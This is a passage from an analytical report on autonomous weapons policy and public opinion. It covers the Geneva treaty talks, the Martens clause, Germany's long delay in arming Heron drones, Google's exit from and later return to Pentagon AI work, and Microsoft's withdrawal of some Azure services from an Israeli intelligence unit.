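China's position has been more ambiguous. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It later defined unacceptable weapons as those that nobody can stop once they start and that teach themselves new behaviour, a definition so narrow that a ban might not cover anything an army would want. It abstained in the General Assembly in 2025.

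Brazil, Ireland and several African states support a binding treaty. Pakistan, which has a hostile neighbor and a large army, has called for a ban since 2013. The UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly asked for binding rules in 2023 and again in August 2026.

### The Martens clause and the public conscience

The campaign's legal appeal to public opinion rests on a sentence by Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and lawyer. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, delegates could not agree on how occupying armies might treat civilians who took up arms. Martens proposed a preamble saying that, in cases the treaty did not cover, people would remain protected by principles drawn from custom, the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience. The 1977 protocols that campaigners now cite repeat the idea.

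Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of the Martens Clause. On the most cautious reading, it restates that customary law still applies where no treaty does, so a weapon is not legal merely because no treaty bans it. Others use the clause to interpret vague rules in favour of humanity. The boldest reading makes public conscience an independent source of law, so that a weapon could be illegal because it offends enough people.

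In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice came close to addressing whether the Martens clause can outlaw a weapon by itself. Britain had argued that the clause does not outlaw a weapon unless a separate rule does. The court called the clause an effective way of dealing with "the rapid evolution of military technology", but could not conclude that using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in every circumstance. The clause did not settle the matter for nuclear weapons after fifty years of protest, so it is unlikely to settle it for autonomous ones.

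Human Rights Watch's 2018 report *Heed the Call* argued that autonomous weapons fail the Martens Clause's test of public conscience, citing polls and statements by governments, scientists, companies and religious leaders. Charli Carpenter's 2013 survey was an early example of such polling. Michael Horowitz had already challenged this use of polls with experiments in 2016. Opposition fell when he described threats or military benefits, so he concluded that anyone who claims to know the public's view of an unfamiliar technology should be modest.

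Horowitz's finding weakens the claim that polls reveal a settled public conscience. But people can sincerely object to a weapon and still come to accept it under pressure. American support for gassing the Japanese grew in 1945 as casualties mounted, and few people would infer that poison gas did not offend the public conscience. However, opponents of gas still outnumbered supporters, whereas Gallup found majority support for autonomous weapons once rivals had them.

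It is also unclear whose conscience counts, since most of the experiments used American respondents and the clause refers to no particular country. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen, who dissented in the 1996 case, looked to General Assembly resolutions for evidence. On his approach, the 163 votes of October 2026 would matter more than any survey, although those governments asked for negotiations and did not declare the weapons unlawful. Polls can support a political argument for a new rule, but they are poor evidence that the rule already exists.

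### Blinding lasers

Campaigners often cite the ban on blinding lasers because governments agreed it by consensus, in the same convention, before any army had used the weapon widely. Sweden and Switzerland raised the idea in 1986, and the ICRC then brought together doctors, lawyers and soldiers to study what lasers do to the eye. Human Rights Watch published reports on American laser programmes in 1995. There was no mass campaign, and most people had probably never heard of the weapon.

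The United States at first resisted a ban, but in September 1995 Defense Secretary William Perry renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently. Six weeks later the convention's members adopted a protocol forbidding the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Armies kept the lasers they used to measure distance, guide bombs and disable sensors, even if these might blind someone by accident.

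The major powers gave up little by accepting the protocol on blinding lasers, because they had other ways to disable a soldier and reason to fear for their own troops. In 1995 a Chinese manufacturer was already advertising a portable laser that could injure eyes from two or three kilometres away. Consensus was possible because no powerful member much wanted the weapon. The case shows that a ban does not need strong public feeling when armies are indifferent, and it suggests that requiring consensus did not in itself make a ban impossible.

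### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

American policy on autonomous weapons predates the campaign's public launch. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch published its first report on the subject, so the report is very unlikely to have caused the directive. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, and Horowitz, who had by then joined the department, ran the office that led the revision.

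The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop. American officials have said that the right level depends on the weapon, the target and the setting. A commander could meet the requirement by deciding where, when and why to launch a weapon that then finds its own target. For example, she might judge that only enemy ships are in an area of open sea, then send a drone to attack radars there.

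Most of the directive concerns testing and approval. Developers must show that a weapon works as intended in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it will end an engagement or ask for instructions when it cannot stay within the commander's limits. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some categories are exempt, including human-supervised defences that protect a base or ship from sudden or massed attacks. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

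The reviews could constrain a programme by delaying it or forcing changes, but the Pentagon designed them to suit itself and can rewrite them. Officials said one aim of the 2023 revision was to correct the belief that the directive banned autonomous weapons. The bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would write part of this system into law.

### Ukraine, the American programmes and Iran

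While diplomats argued about definitions, armies deployed weapons with more autonomy. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so manufacturers have added software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and steers the drone for the last few hundred metres. In 2025 the American-German company Auterion agreed to supply Ukraine with 33,000 such guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. These drones are not fully autonomous, because a human still selects the target. But Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets by itself.

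Outsiders struggle to establish how often machines make that choice. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as already a reality. Yet at a press conference in August, neither the UN nor the ICRC could say for certain that anyone had used one, Swissinfo reported. The ICRC's definition may partly explain the difference, since it does not mention AI and arguably covers old technology such as landmines and some air defences. In 2021 UN investigators suggested that a Turkish-made drone had attacked retreating fighters in Libya on its own the year before, but they did not establish that it had killed anyone.

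The United States announced its Replicator programme in August 2023, promising thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it had delivered hundreds by the deadline. The Pentagon moved the work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and then made the $54.6 billion request for that group. In July 2025 Hegseth told the services to buy small drones much faster and removed rules that had slowed purchases. Many of these drones have human pilots, but the spending still rose in the years when the General Assembly was passing its resolutions.

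AI also helped American forces choose targets in Iran. US Central Command said it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. Within a week Bloomberg reported that AI was a key tool for speeding up the military's operations. The commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed that his staff used AI to sift data but said humans would always decide what to shoot. On the first day a missile hit a girls' school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, according to Iranian officials. The New York Times reported that a preliminary American inquiry blamed outdated target data.

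A treaty on autonomous weapons would not have applied to the Iran strikes as Cooper described them, since a person approved each target. The Geneva talks leave out decision support, which the General Assembly handles separately. So far the Assembly has arranged only informal exchanges of views on it. Neither the proposed treaty nor most of the polls about killer robots therefore covered the use of AI that did most to speed up the bombing in 2026.

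### Victims to photograph and a line to draw

Scholars of activism have long observed that campaigns do best when they can show physical harm to innocent people and blame somebody for it. The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer apply this to autonomous weapons in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), arguing that the campaign against landmines is a poor model because campaigners had no victims to show and because autonomy is a function that many kinds of weapon can have, not a physical object like a mine. Campaigners have used fiction instead, such as the Future of Life Institute's 2017 film *Slaughterbots*, in which swarms of tiny drones murder students. The film drew millions of views.

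The ban on blinding lasers counts against the first half of this argument, since it too was adopted without many photographed victims. Recent wars have also produced victims of strikes that software helped to plan. In 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its analysts checked each target. Stop Killer Robots (2026) cited the report in its lobbying brief for the Review Conference, along with coverage of Ukraine's drones and the American strikes on Iran.

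These cases did not move the talks, and one reason may be that a photograph cannot show whether a weapon was autonomous. A landmine injury shows which weapon caused it, but a drone strike leaves the same wound whether a person or a program picked the target, and the army controls the logs that record which it was. The campaign therefore has no public proof linking the victims to the feature it wants to ban.

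Defining which weapons the rules should cover is a real difficulty, and governments that want no rules can use it to object. Bruun and colleagues describe members of the expert group arguing over whether to keep the word "lethal", which might exclude weapons that wound people or destroy property. Members also disagreed about "identify". India, Japan and Singapore wanted it in the definition so that it would not cover guided missiles, while Britain, Switzerland and others feared that it would make the definition too narrow. The researchers say these apparently technical disputes reflect vested interests in how much the rules should cover.

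Most states have nonetheless moved towards a workable treaty structure, which would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with the law of war and regulate the rest. Campaigners would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, a simpler rule that resembles the one in the landmine treaty. In the last hours of the November conference, states disagreed about whether to "negotiate" at all, and a better definition would not have resolved Russia's objection.

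### The four questions

In more than a decade of polls, majorities in most of the countries surveyed have said they dislike autonomous weapons. There is much less evidence that they feel strongly about the issue. Thousands of AI researchers signed an open letter against the weapons in 2015, but the issue has not decided any election, and Americans' opposition shrinks when a rival country adopts them first.

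Foreign and defence ministries made the decisions behind closed doors, and those that blocked a treaty risked little by doing so. Russia's government faces no competitive elections, and American diplomats answered to a president whose voters rarely hear of the Geneva talks. The United States did lobby other governments, which suggests that it preferred not to be isolated, but the Saturday compromise spared it that embarrassment.

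After thirteen years the campaign had won the 2019 principles, a large annual vote and a mandate to draft something by 2028. No government appears to have cancelled a weapon because of these. The new mandate may delay a treaty. Bruun and colleagues noted that the previous mandate made states cautious about acting in other forums, because they were waiting to see what the Geneva talks would produce.

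Military value explains the failure better than the consensus rule does. The rule did not prevent the laser ban in 1995, when the United States and China could give up the weapon with little military loss. Autonomous drones are useful to any army whose radio links an enemy can jam, and the states most opposed to a treaty include those building such drones fastest. The chair of the expert group warned in March 2026 that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty, Le Poidevin reported. The landmine precedent suggests that they could get one within a few years, without the United States or Russia. Such a treaty would be a good test of public opinion's influence only if it bound a country that wanted the weapons, such as France, or one that expects to need them against Russia, such as Finland. Both were among the 42 countries that said they were ready to move towards negotiations.

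## Germany's delayed purchase of armed drones

Germany, one of the countries now ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons, spent almost ten years deciding whether to put missiles on a drone. A crew on the ground steers the drone, the Israeli Heron TP, and decides when to fire, so it is not an autonomous weapon. The case is nevertheless the clearest test of whether public opinion can delay a purchase, because the armed forces wanted the missiles, defence ministers asked for them, and by the end a finished contract was waiting for a vote.

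### From the request to the refusal, 2012 to 2020

In August 2012 Defence Minister Thomas de Maizière said that the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, wanted armed drones. According to *Die Drohnen des Herrn de Maizière* (Daase, 2012), it planned to lease some until 2015, then buy its own, and from 2020 fly a European model developed with Britain and France. The delay that followed had causes besides public opinion. In 2013 de Maizière had to cancel the Euro Hawk, a surveillance drone that had cost more than €500 million and could not get clearance for European airspace, which made it a bad time to request another drone. Later the American manufacturer General Atomics went to court over Germany's choice of an Israeli aircraft.

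The Social Democrats (SPD), the junior partner to Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats in the governing coalition, at first blocked the whole Heron TP lease, according to Globes' *German coalition partner opposes arming Israeli UAVs*. In 2018 they accepted a compromise under which Germany would lease drones that could carry missiles but leave them unarmed. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, would decide on weapons separately after a thorough legal and ethical assessment. Forum DL21 (2020), a group on the SPD's left, later quoted that clause back at the party. The decision to lease came on 13 June 2018, according to IMI (2019), a German anti-militarist research group. Globes put the value of the deal at $600 million.

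The defence ministry held its promised debate in 2020 and on 3 July sent parliament a report in favour of arming the drones. The ministry planned to fly them in Afghanistan from 2021 and in Mali from 2024, according to the parliamentary paper *Kosten und Nutzen der „Drohnendebatte“*. It also drafted rules to meet the SPD's objections. Pilots would work from camps in the country of the mission rather than from thousands of miles away, and armed use would need parliament's approval. By October the SPD seemed close to agreeing, according to RUSI's *The Latecomer*.

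In December 2020 the SPD refused to support the purchase. Norbert Walter-Borjans, one of the party's two leaders, said that the line between defending soldiers' lives and "killing with a joystick" was extremely thin, and that the Bundestag had not debated the matter enough (DW's *No armed drones for the German army — for now* (2020)). The SPD's defence spokesman, Fritz Felgentreu, announced his resignation (World BEYOND War's *German Government Coalition In Turmoil* (2020)). The defence ministry needs the budget committee's approval for any purchase above €25 million, and the finance ministry had to forward the contract to the committee. Olaf Scholz, the finance minister and a Social Democrat, did not forward it.

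### A plurality in favour and a party against

Only a minority of Germans opposed armed drones before this refusal. In July and August 2020, Ipsos interviewed 2,277 randomly chosen residents in person for the Bundeswehr's research centre, the ZMSBw. *Sicherheits- und verteidigungspolitisches Meinungsbild in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (Steinbrecher, Graf and colleagues, 2021) reports that 41 per cent favoured equipping the Bundeswehr with armed drones, 26 per cent were against and 26 per cent had mixed views. Support had grown by 10 percentage points since 2014. The centre belongs to the ministry that wanted the drones, but the survey question was plainly worded.

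The 41 per cent probably did not care very much about the issue. Respondents' main worries that summer were climate change, inflation, immigration and the pandemic. Only 16 per cent felt well informed about the Bundeswehr's missions abroad, where the drones would fly, and 48 per cent felt badly informed. Probably few of them would have left a party because it withheld missiles from five leased drones.

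The opponents were fewer but knew which politicians to pressure. Peace groups had been protesting at the Jagel air base in northern Germany, and two former members of the American drone programme, Lisa Ling and Cian Westmoreland, wrote to the SPD's members of parliament. On the night of 15 December a campaigner in Berlin rang the American activist Nick Mottern and told him "We won". Mottern (2020) attributes the victory to a surprising surge of opposition among the SPD's parliamentarians. Campaigners have an interest in crediting their work for that surge, but the letters and protests were aimed at the people who changed their minds.

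The SPD held only 153 of the 709 seats in the Bundestag, but as the Christian Democrats' coalition partner it could block the arming of drones. The liberal FDP and the far-right AfD also supported arming, and together with the Christian Democrats they had a majority. But the Christian Democrats and the FDP fell short by themselves, the Christian Democrats would not work with the AfD, and a coalition seldom survives one partner outvoting the other. Walter-Borjans and his co-leader, Saskia Esken, owed their posts to a 2019 ballot of party members, in which they drew heavily on the party's left to beat a pair that included Scholz. The decision in December 2020 therefore depended on the opinion of a section of one party.

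### An experiment in Italy, Poland and Germany

In the German debate, the Christian Democrats argued that drones protect soldiers, while opponents pointed to dead civilians and to strikes on people whom nobody had properly identified. Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025), in *Comparative public attitudes about drone strikes*, tested these arguments on 5,485 people in four surveys, two in Italy and one each in Poland and Germany. The German survey, in May 2022, had 1,139 respondents.

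All respondents read an invented news story in which al-Qaeda in Yemen had tried to blow up an airliner from their country. A randomly chosen fifth then read that their government planned to send paratroopers against the terrorists' bases, and the rest read that it planned a drone strike. Some of the drone stories added that no soldiers would be at risk, and some of those also included a statement that drone strikes had often killed civilians, or that the targets behaved like terrorists but might not be confirmed ones. Respondents rated the plan from 1 (definitely should not go ahead) to 7 (definitely should).

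Across the four surveys, paratroopers scored 3.77 and drones 4.00, a small difference. Adding that no soldiers would be at risk took the figure only to 4.06, although respondents did understand that drones meant fewer military deaths. The warning about civilians lowered support by 0.27 standard deviations and the warning about unconfirmed targets by 0.23. (The article describes the first as a fall of more than a point, but 0.27 standard deviations is about 0.6 of a point on this scale.)

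Alparone and colleagues conclude that people in all three countries prefer drones to troops, and that governments may meet little resistance to them. That conclusion is too strong for Germany, where the difference between drones and paratroopers was not statistically significant. The warning about civilian deaths, the opponents' best argument, reduced support in Germany as it did in the other two countries. The ministry's best argument had very little effect there, a few weeks after parliament had decided in the ministry's favour. However, the survey described a raid on another country, and Germans might have been more supportive of what the ministry had asked for, which was missiles to protect its own convoys and camps.

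### The invasion of Ukraine and the vote of April 2022

The SPD won the September 2021 election, and Scholz became chancellor in a coalition with the Greens and the FDP. Their coalition agreement, published that November, promised to allow armed drones within the parliamentary term, under binding and transparent conditions, and rejected extrajudicial killing. The Greens had been "fiercely opposed" less than a year before, according to SpaceWar's *German government at odds over armed drones*. The SPD and the Greens had given up their objection in principle three months before Russia invaded Ukraine.

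The government had four years to keep its promise on armed drones, but the vote came within six weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On 27 February 2022 Scholz announced a special fund of €100 billion for the Bundeswehr and said that the government would press ahead with arming the Heron drone. On 6 April the defence and budget committees approved €152.6 million for 140 missiles, 60 of them for training (Shephard Media's *Germany bites the bullet and arms Heron TPs*). The defence ministry said that Russia's attack had "fundamentally changed the security situation", according to the newspaper Prothom Alo. In June the defence minister, who like Scholz belonged to the party that had delayed the decision, the Social Democrats, told parliament that arming drones was one of the decisions that had dragged on far too long (Bundesregierung, 2022).

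Public opinion also changed, but mostly about Russia. In 2020 Germans were divided over whether Russia was a threat, and their view of the country had improved slightly since 2019. In the ZMSBw survey of June and July 2022, a clear majority saw Russia as a threat, and nearly 60 per cent wanted higher defence spending, up from 42 per cent two years earlier. The share who saw Russia as a military threat reached 67 per cent in spring 2025 (ZMSBw 2025). Opinion on armed drones had less room to change, because supporters already outnumbered opponents.

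The war was an odd reason to arm this aircraft. Anja Dahlmann, a drone expert at a Berlin research institute, told DW in 2020 that an enemy with air defences would quickly shoot down such slow drones, and that they made sense only against insurgents. Jennings noted in *Germany to arm UAVs* (2022) that the Bundeswehr still spoke in April 2022 of protecting soldiers on deployments abroad. But Germany ended both missions for which it wanted armed drones before it could have used them. Its troops left Afghanistan in June 2021 and Mali at the end of 2023, before the two years allowed for delivering the missiles were up.

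### Attack drones with AI guidance

The Bundeswehr's next armed drones are closer to the weapons that campaigners fear. In April 2025 the ministry ordered trial batches of loitering munitions, small drones that search or circle before crashing into their target and destroying themselves, from two young companies, Helsing and Stark. Helsing's HX-2 weighs about 12 kilograms and can fly up to 100 kilometres. Like the guidance kits supplied to Ukraine, it has software that keeps following a target despite jamming, and a person is supposed to approve the strike.

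In February 2026 the budget committee approved the first large orders, reportedly about €270 million for each company. The step from trial to purchase took ten months, compared with almost ten years for the Heron's missiles. The debate was mainly about the price, the drones' mixed results in trials and the American investor Peter Thiel's stake in Stark. In line with these concerns, the committee reportedly capped the framework contracts at about €1 billion per company, far below what the ministry had planned, and wanted a say before the ministry ordered more. These conditions limit the purchase, but they concern money and suppliers and leave open how much the software may decide.

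The armed forces' own AI concept, whose public version appeared in August 2026, places autonomous functions under "meaningful human discretion and human control" within a chain of command. Masuhr and Schaal (2026), in *Die Einschläge kommen näher*, a study from the Bundeswehr's university in Hamburg, urge the ministry to explain publicly what the phrase requires in practice. They also report a survey from late 2025 in which 41 per cent of Germans opposed "autonomous weapon systems (such as drones)" and 27 per cent supported them. When the question specified that the machine would decide to kill, opposition rose and support fell by about ten points each. In the same survey, 87 per cent wanted people to keep control, and 76 per cent put soldiers' lives ahead of doubts about autonomy.

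The purchase of a weapon that a plurality supported failed in 2020, while the purchase of a weapon much closer to one that a plurality opposed was approved in 2026. The comparison is inexact, because most people who hear "autonomous" don't picture a drone whose operator approves the target. It still counts against the view that the balance of opinion decides these purchases. In November 2026 the budget committee approved six military projects worth almost €1.5 billion in one sitting (hartpunkt's *1,5 Milliarden Euro*, 2026). That month the government told parliament that the law sets the same requirements for armed unmanned systems as for any other weapon (Bundestag's *Vorgaben beim Einsatz bewaffneter unbemannter Systeme*, 2026).

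### The four questions

The public mildly favoured armed drones, and opponents felt more strongly than supporters. The best-known resignation, however, was that of Felgentreu, who supported the drones. It had no effect because his party could do without him.

The SPD's leaders made the decision nine months before an election, when they stood to lose votes on the left to the Greens and the Left Party, which both opposed arming drones. Once the Greens had signed the same coalition agreement as the SPD, voters who opposed armed drones had only the Left Party to turn to, and it had barely made it back into parliament. The SPD therefore risked losing fewer votes by agreeing to armed drones even before Russia invaded Ukraine.

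The refusal of December 2020 lasted sixteen months, but the whole delay, from de Maizière's announcement to the vote, lasted nine years and seven months. German soldiers spent the rest of the Afghan mission without armed drones. The SPD's resistance caused a good part of the delay, but the Euro Hawk and the lawsuit also contributed. Even approval in December 2020 would probably have come too late for Afghanistan.

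Party tactics are the most serious alternative to public opinion as an explanation for the SPD's refusal. The party's official reason, that there had been too little debate, is weak. The defence analyst Ulrike Franke wrote in Internationale Politik (2021) that hardly any security topic had been debated so intensively, and the Greens' Tobias Lindner, who opposed the drones, told the SPD to pick a side. But a party that delays a decision because of an election is worried about some group's opinion, so tactics were more a way that opinion affected the decision than a separate cause.

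Cost explains very little of the SPD's refusal. The party had accepted the much more expensive lease, and in the same month as the refusal it voted to fund development of the Eurodrone, a European aircraft that will also carry weapons.

Legal doubts were sincere and long-standing. Germany's constitution forbids wars of aggression and gives international law precedence over federal statutes, and in 2014 Defence Minister Ursula von der Leyen promised parliament that the Bundeswehr would use drones only within the law and with the Bundestag's consent. These doubts probably shaped the conditions for using armed drones, such as basing pilots in theatre. But the law cannot explain why the decision changed between December 2020 and April 2022, because the constitution was the same on both dates.

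## Google and Project Maven: employee protest and military contracts

In Germany, a junior coalition party delayed a weapon that most of parliament would have accepted. In 2018, protest by a few thousand Google employees led the company to end its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, although the employees had no formal say over it.

### What Maven did and what Google supplied

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Engineers trained software on a large number of images in which people had marked vehicles, buildings and other objects. The software then picked out the same kinds of object, initially 38, in new footage for an analyst to check. It was meant to support human decisions, but its output could still lead to a strike, because officers use drone video to find and follow targets.

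Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 under a contract reportedly worth about $9 million. According to The Week's *Project Maven*, the company told staff that its work was for "non-offensive purposes" and used only open-source object recognition software available to any Google Cloud customer. This was weak reassurance, since software that identifies a truck for an analyst can also help someone target it.

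### The protest of 2018

Most employees heard about the contract early in 2018. By April, thousands had signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel it and to promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". Extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) show that the signatories made a commercial argument as well as a moral one, warning that Maven would damage the brand and make it harder to compete for talent when Google was already struggling to keep the public's trust.

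Nearly 4,000 people, roughly one in twenty of the workforce, had signed by mid-May. Some had also resigned, in what Gizmodo (2018) called the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Gizmodo counted about a dozen resignations, according to the teaching site Software Ethics Casebook, while Kelleher (2018) wrote of dozens in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. More than a thousand AI researchers outside the company signed a letter supporting the protest.

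On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following March. The signatories had wanted it cancelled immediately, but the work continued for some months. Days later, as AP reported, Pichai published AI principles. Google promised not to design or deploy weapons, or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help others to do so. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

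These principles would not clearly have excluded Maven. A lawyer could argue that the software's main purpose was to sort video, and no treaty or agency defines the accepted norms of surveillance. Still, the principles had some effect on later business. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required.

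### Maven without Google

Palantir, a data-analysis company that had worked for American intelligence agencies since its early years, took over much of the work, and Amazon and Microsoft supplied other parts. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract, worth up to $480 million, to extend the Maven Smart System, as it was now called, to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world (Albon (2024), *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling above $1 billion. The ceiling is the most that officials may order, so it overstates what they have spent, but the whole project had cost only about $70 million in its first year.

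The number of Maven users grew even faster, from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). A senior official attributed much of that growth to the Iran war.

Besides spotting objects in video, Maven now combines intelligence from many sources for commanders and speeds up choosing and striking targets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it had helped American forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran, or about 340 a day. He also said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Staff also use it for logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*).

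In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of September, which gives it a regular place in the budget. Jamison (2026), in *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027*, reports that a later Feinberg memo directed $244 million to Palantir through 2027. Wakeman (2026), in *Palantir's no-bid pipeline just got bigger*, found that the memo skipped the usual process for justifying a purchase from a single supplier. Palantir has therefore become a sole supplier whose refusal could stop a program, but it has built its business on this work and is very unlikely to refuse.

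### Google's return to military work

Google gradually returned to military contracting. In 2021 it and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, and it later supplied its Gemini models to the Pentagon's three million personnel, as The Next Web reports.

By then Google had dropped its 2018 pledge. On 4 February 2025 it replaced its principles with a shorter text that no longer mentioned weapons or surveillance and promised "appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law and human rights (Jersey Evening Post (2025) compares the two versions). In Google's *Responsible AI*, two of its executives wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Fortune (2025) noted that the change came a few weeks after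 Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. Google was also following several rivals that had loosened their own limits on military work in 2024.

The next big protest came in April 2026, when Google was negotiating to put Gemini on the Pentagon's classified networks. More than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, asked Pichai to refuse, AFP (2026) reported. They mainly argued that Google cannot monitor what happens on a classified network, so it would have to take the Pentagon's word that nobody was using Gemini for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Google signed the deal within days of their request.

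The contract lets the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful government purpose. Under such "any lawful use" terms, the supplier sets no limits on a government's use of its AI beyond the law. The contract also states that the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Lawyers told Nolan (2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*) that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock, said Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that interfered with a lawful use.

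On 1 May the Pentagon announced similar agreements with eight companies, listed in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). According to DW, the Pentagon left out Anthropic because of a dispute between them over safety restrictions.

### Whether engineers still have bargaining power

In 2018 few people could build systems of this kind, and every large technology company wanted to hire them. An engineer who left Google over Maven could find a comparable job within weeks, while Google would have struggled to replace her. Staff could therefore threaten to resign at little risk to themselves, and the threat was hard enough for managers to ignore that it worked even though few people resigned.

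About a thousand employees eventually signed the 2026 letter, or one in two hundred of a workforce that had more than doubled. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened staff and that companies hoped AI might replace engineers. She also said that Google had made it harder to organise by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. According to a DeepMind researcher in the same article, many colleagues did not know about the contract because managers had never announced it.

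Google had also become more willing to fire employees. In April 2024 it fired about 50 after sit-ins over Project Nimbus. At least one of these disputes was still unresolved in July 2026, when a court allowed part of a former employee's retaliation suit to go ahead, according to Reason's *Retaliation Lawsuit Against Google by Ex-Employee Who Engaged in Anti-Israel Protests* (2026).

Leading AI researchers were still scarce in 2025, when companies were paying enormous sums for them, and some were among the protesters. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, argued his case to Google's chief scientist over lunch and drafted limits for government contracts. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that the company never evaluated his draft. He then resigned, as did a Google director in June (Collins (2026), *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*) and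 two more DeepMind staff in October. One of those two, Andreas Kirsch, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI, according to 王 (2026), *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese account of the interviews. None of these resignations changed the contract.

The biggest change since Maven was that Google had more to lose by agreeing to its staff's demands. It gave up a small contract when it refused Maven, but refusing in 2026 would have put much larger federal business at risk, and managers had just watched the Pentagon label Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing its terms. Engineers who quit on principle also had fewer places to go, because eight companies had accepted broadly the same terms.

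Some staff have turned to more formal pressure. In May 2026 two unions asked Google to recognise them at DeepMind's London office, where they would represent around 1,000 people (Fortune, 2026). The often-quoted 98 per cent vote in favour covered only one union's members, not the whole office (Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*). Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body (Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026)).

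Sofia Liguori, the other engineer who left in October, had stopped work the day after the Pentagon contract became public, using sick leave and holiday, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Breese (2026) reported in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that her public challenge helped make Google drop its ban on criticism by former staff. That change may make it easier for future protesters to speak, but the military work continues.

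### Microsoft and the Israeli phone recordings

Microsoft's case is the best evidence that a large company will still withdraw a service from a military customer. In May 2025 the company said it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza. On 6 August The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls made by civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. On 15 August Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by an outside law firm.

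On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report and that the company had disabled some of the storage and AI services involved. He explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had read only Microsoft's own business records, because its privacy rules prevented them from opening a customer's files. He thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information the company could not access. Microsoft's standard terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, so Smith was enforcing an existing rule. Microsoft continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

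According to The New Arab, employees had been protesting for more than a year, and about a dozen had been fired or arrested. Smith didn't credit them, but he addressed the announcement to staff and acknowledged that many of them cared about the subject. Neither journalists nor employees had got this far alone. Most likely, journalists supplied the proof and employees made it awkward to ignore.

The effect on Israeli surveillance may have been small. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to an excerpt published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Google and Amazon gave no substantive reply when the digital-rights group EFF raised similar concerns. Breese notes that the Nimbus contract bars both companies from denying services to particular parts of the Israeli government, so Google had agreed not to take the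 step that Microsoft took.

### Employees and the public

The public had little to do with the Maven protest, though journalists often describe it as a case of public unease stopping a military project. Few Americans had heard of Maven, and the nine-country survey of early 2026 suggests that they object less to this kind of decision support than to autonomous killing. If Google had polled Americans in 2018, it might well have found support for the contract.

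Google's staff were younger, better educated and more international than American voters, and many had joined a company that made search engines and email. Laura Nolan has said that today's protesters did not expect to work for a defence contractor, and this was at least as true of the protesters in 2018. Public opinion mattered indirectly, because managers feared damage to the brand once newspapers reported the story.

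### One company or the whole market

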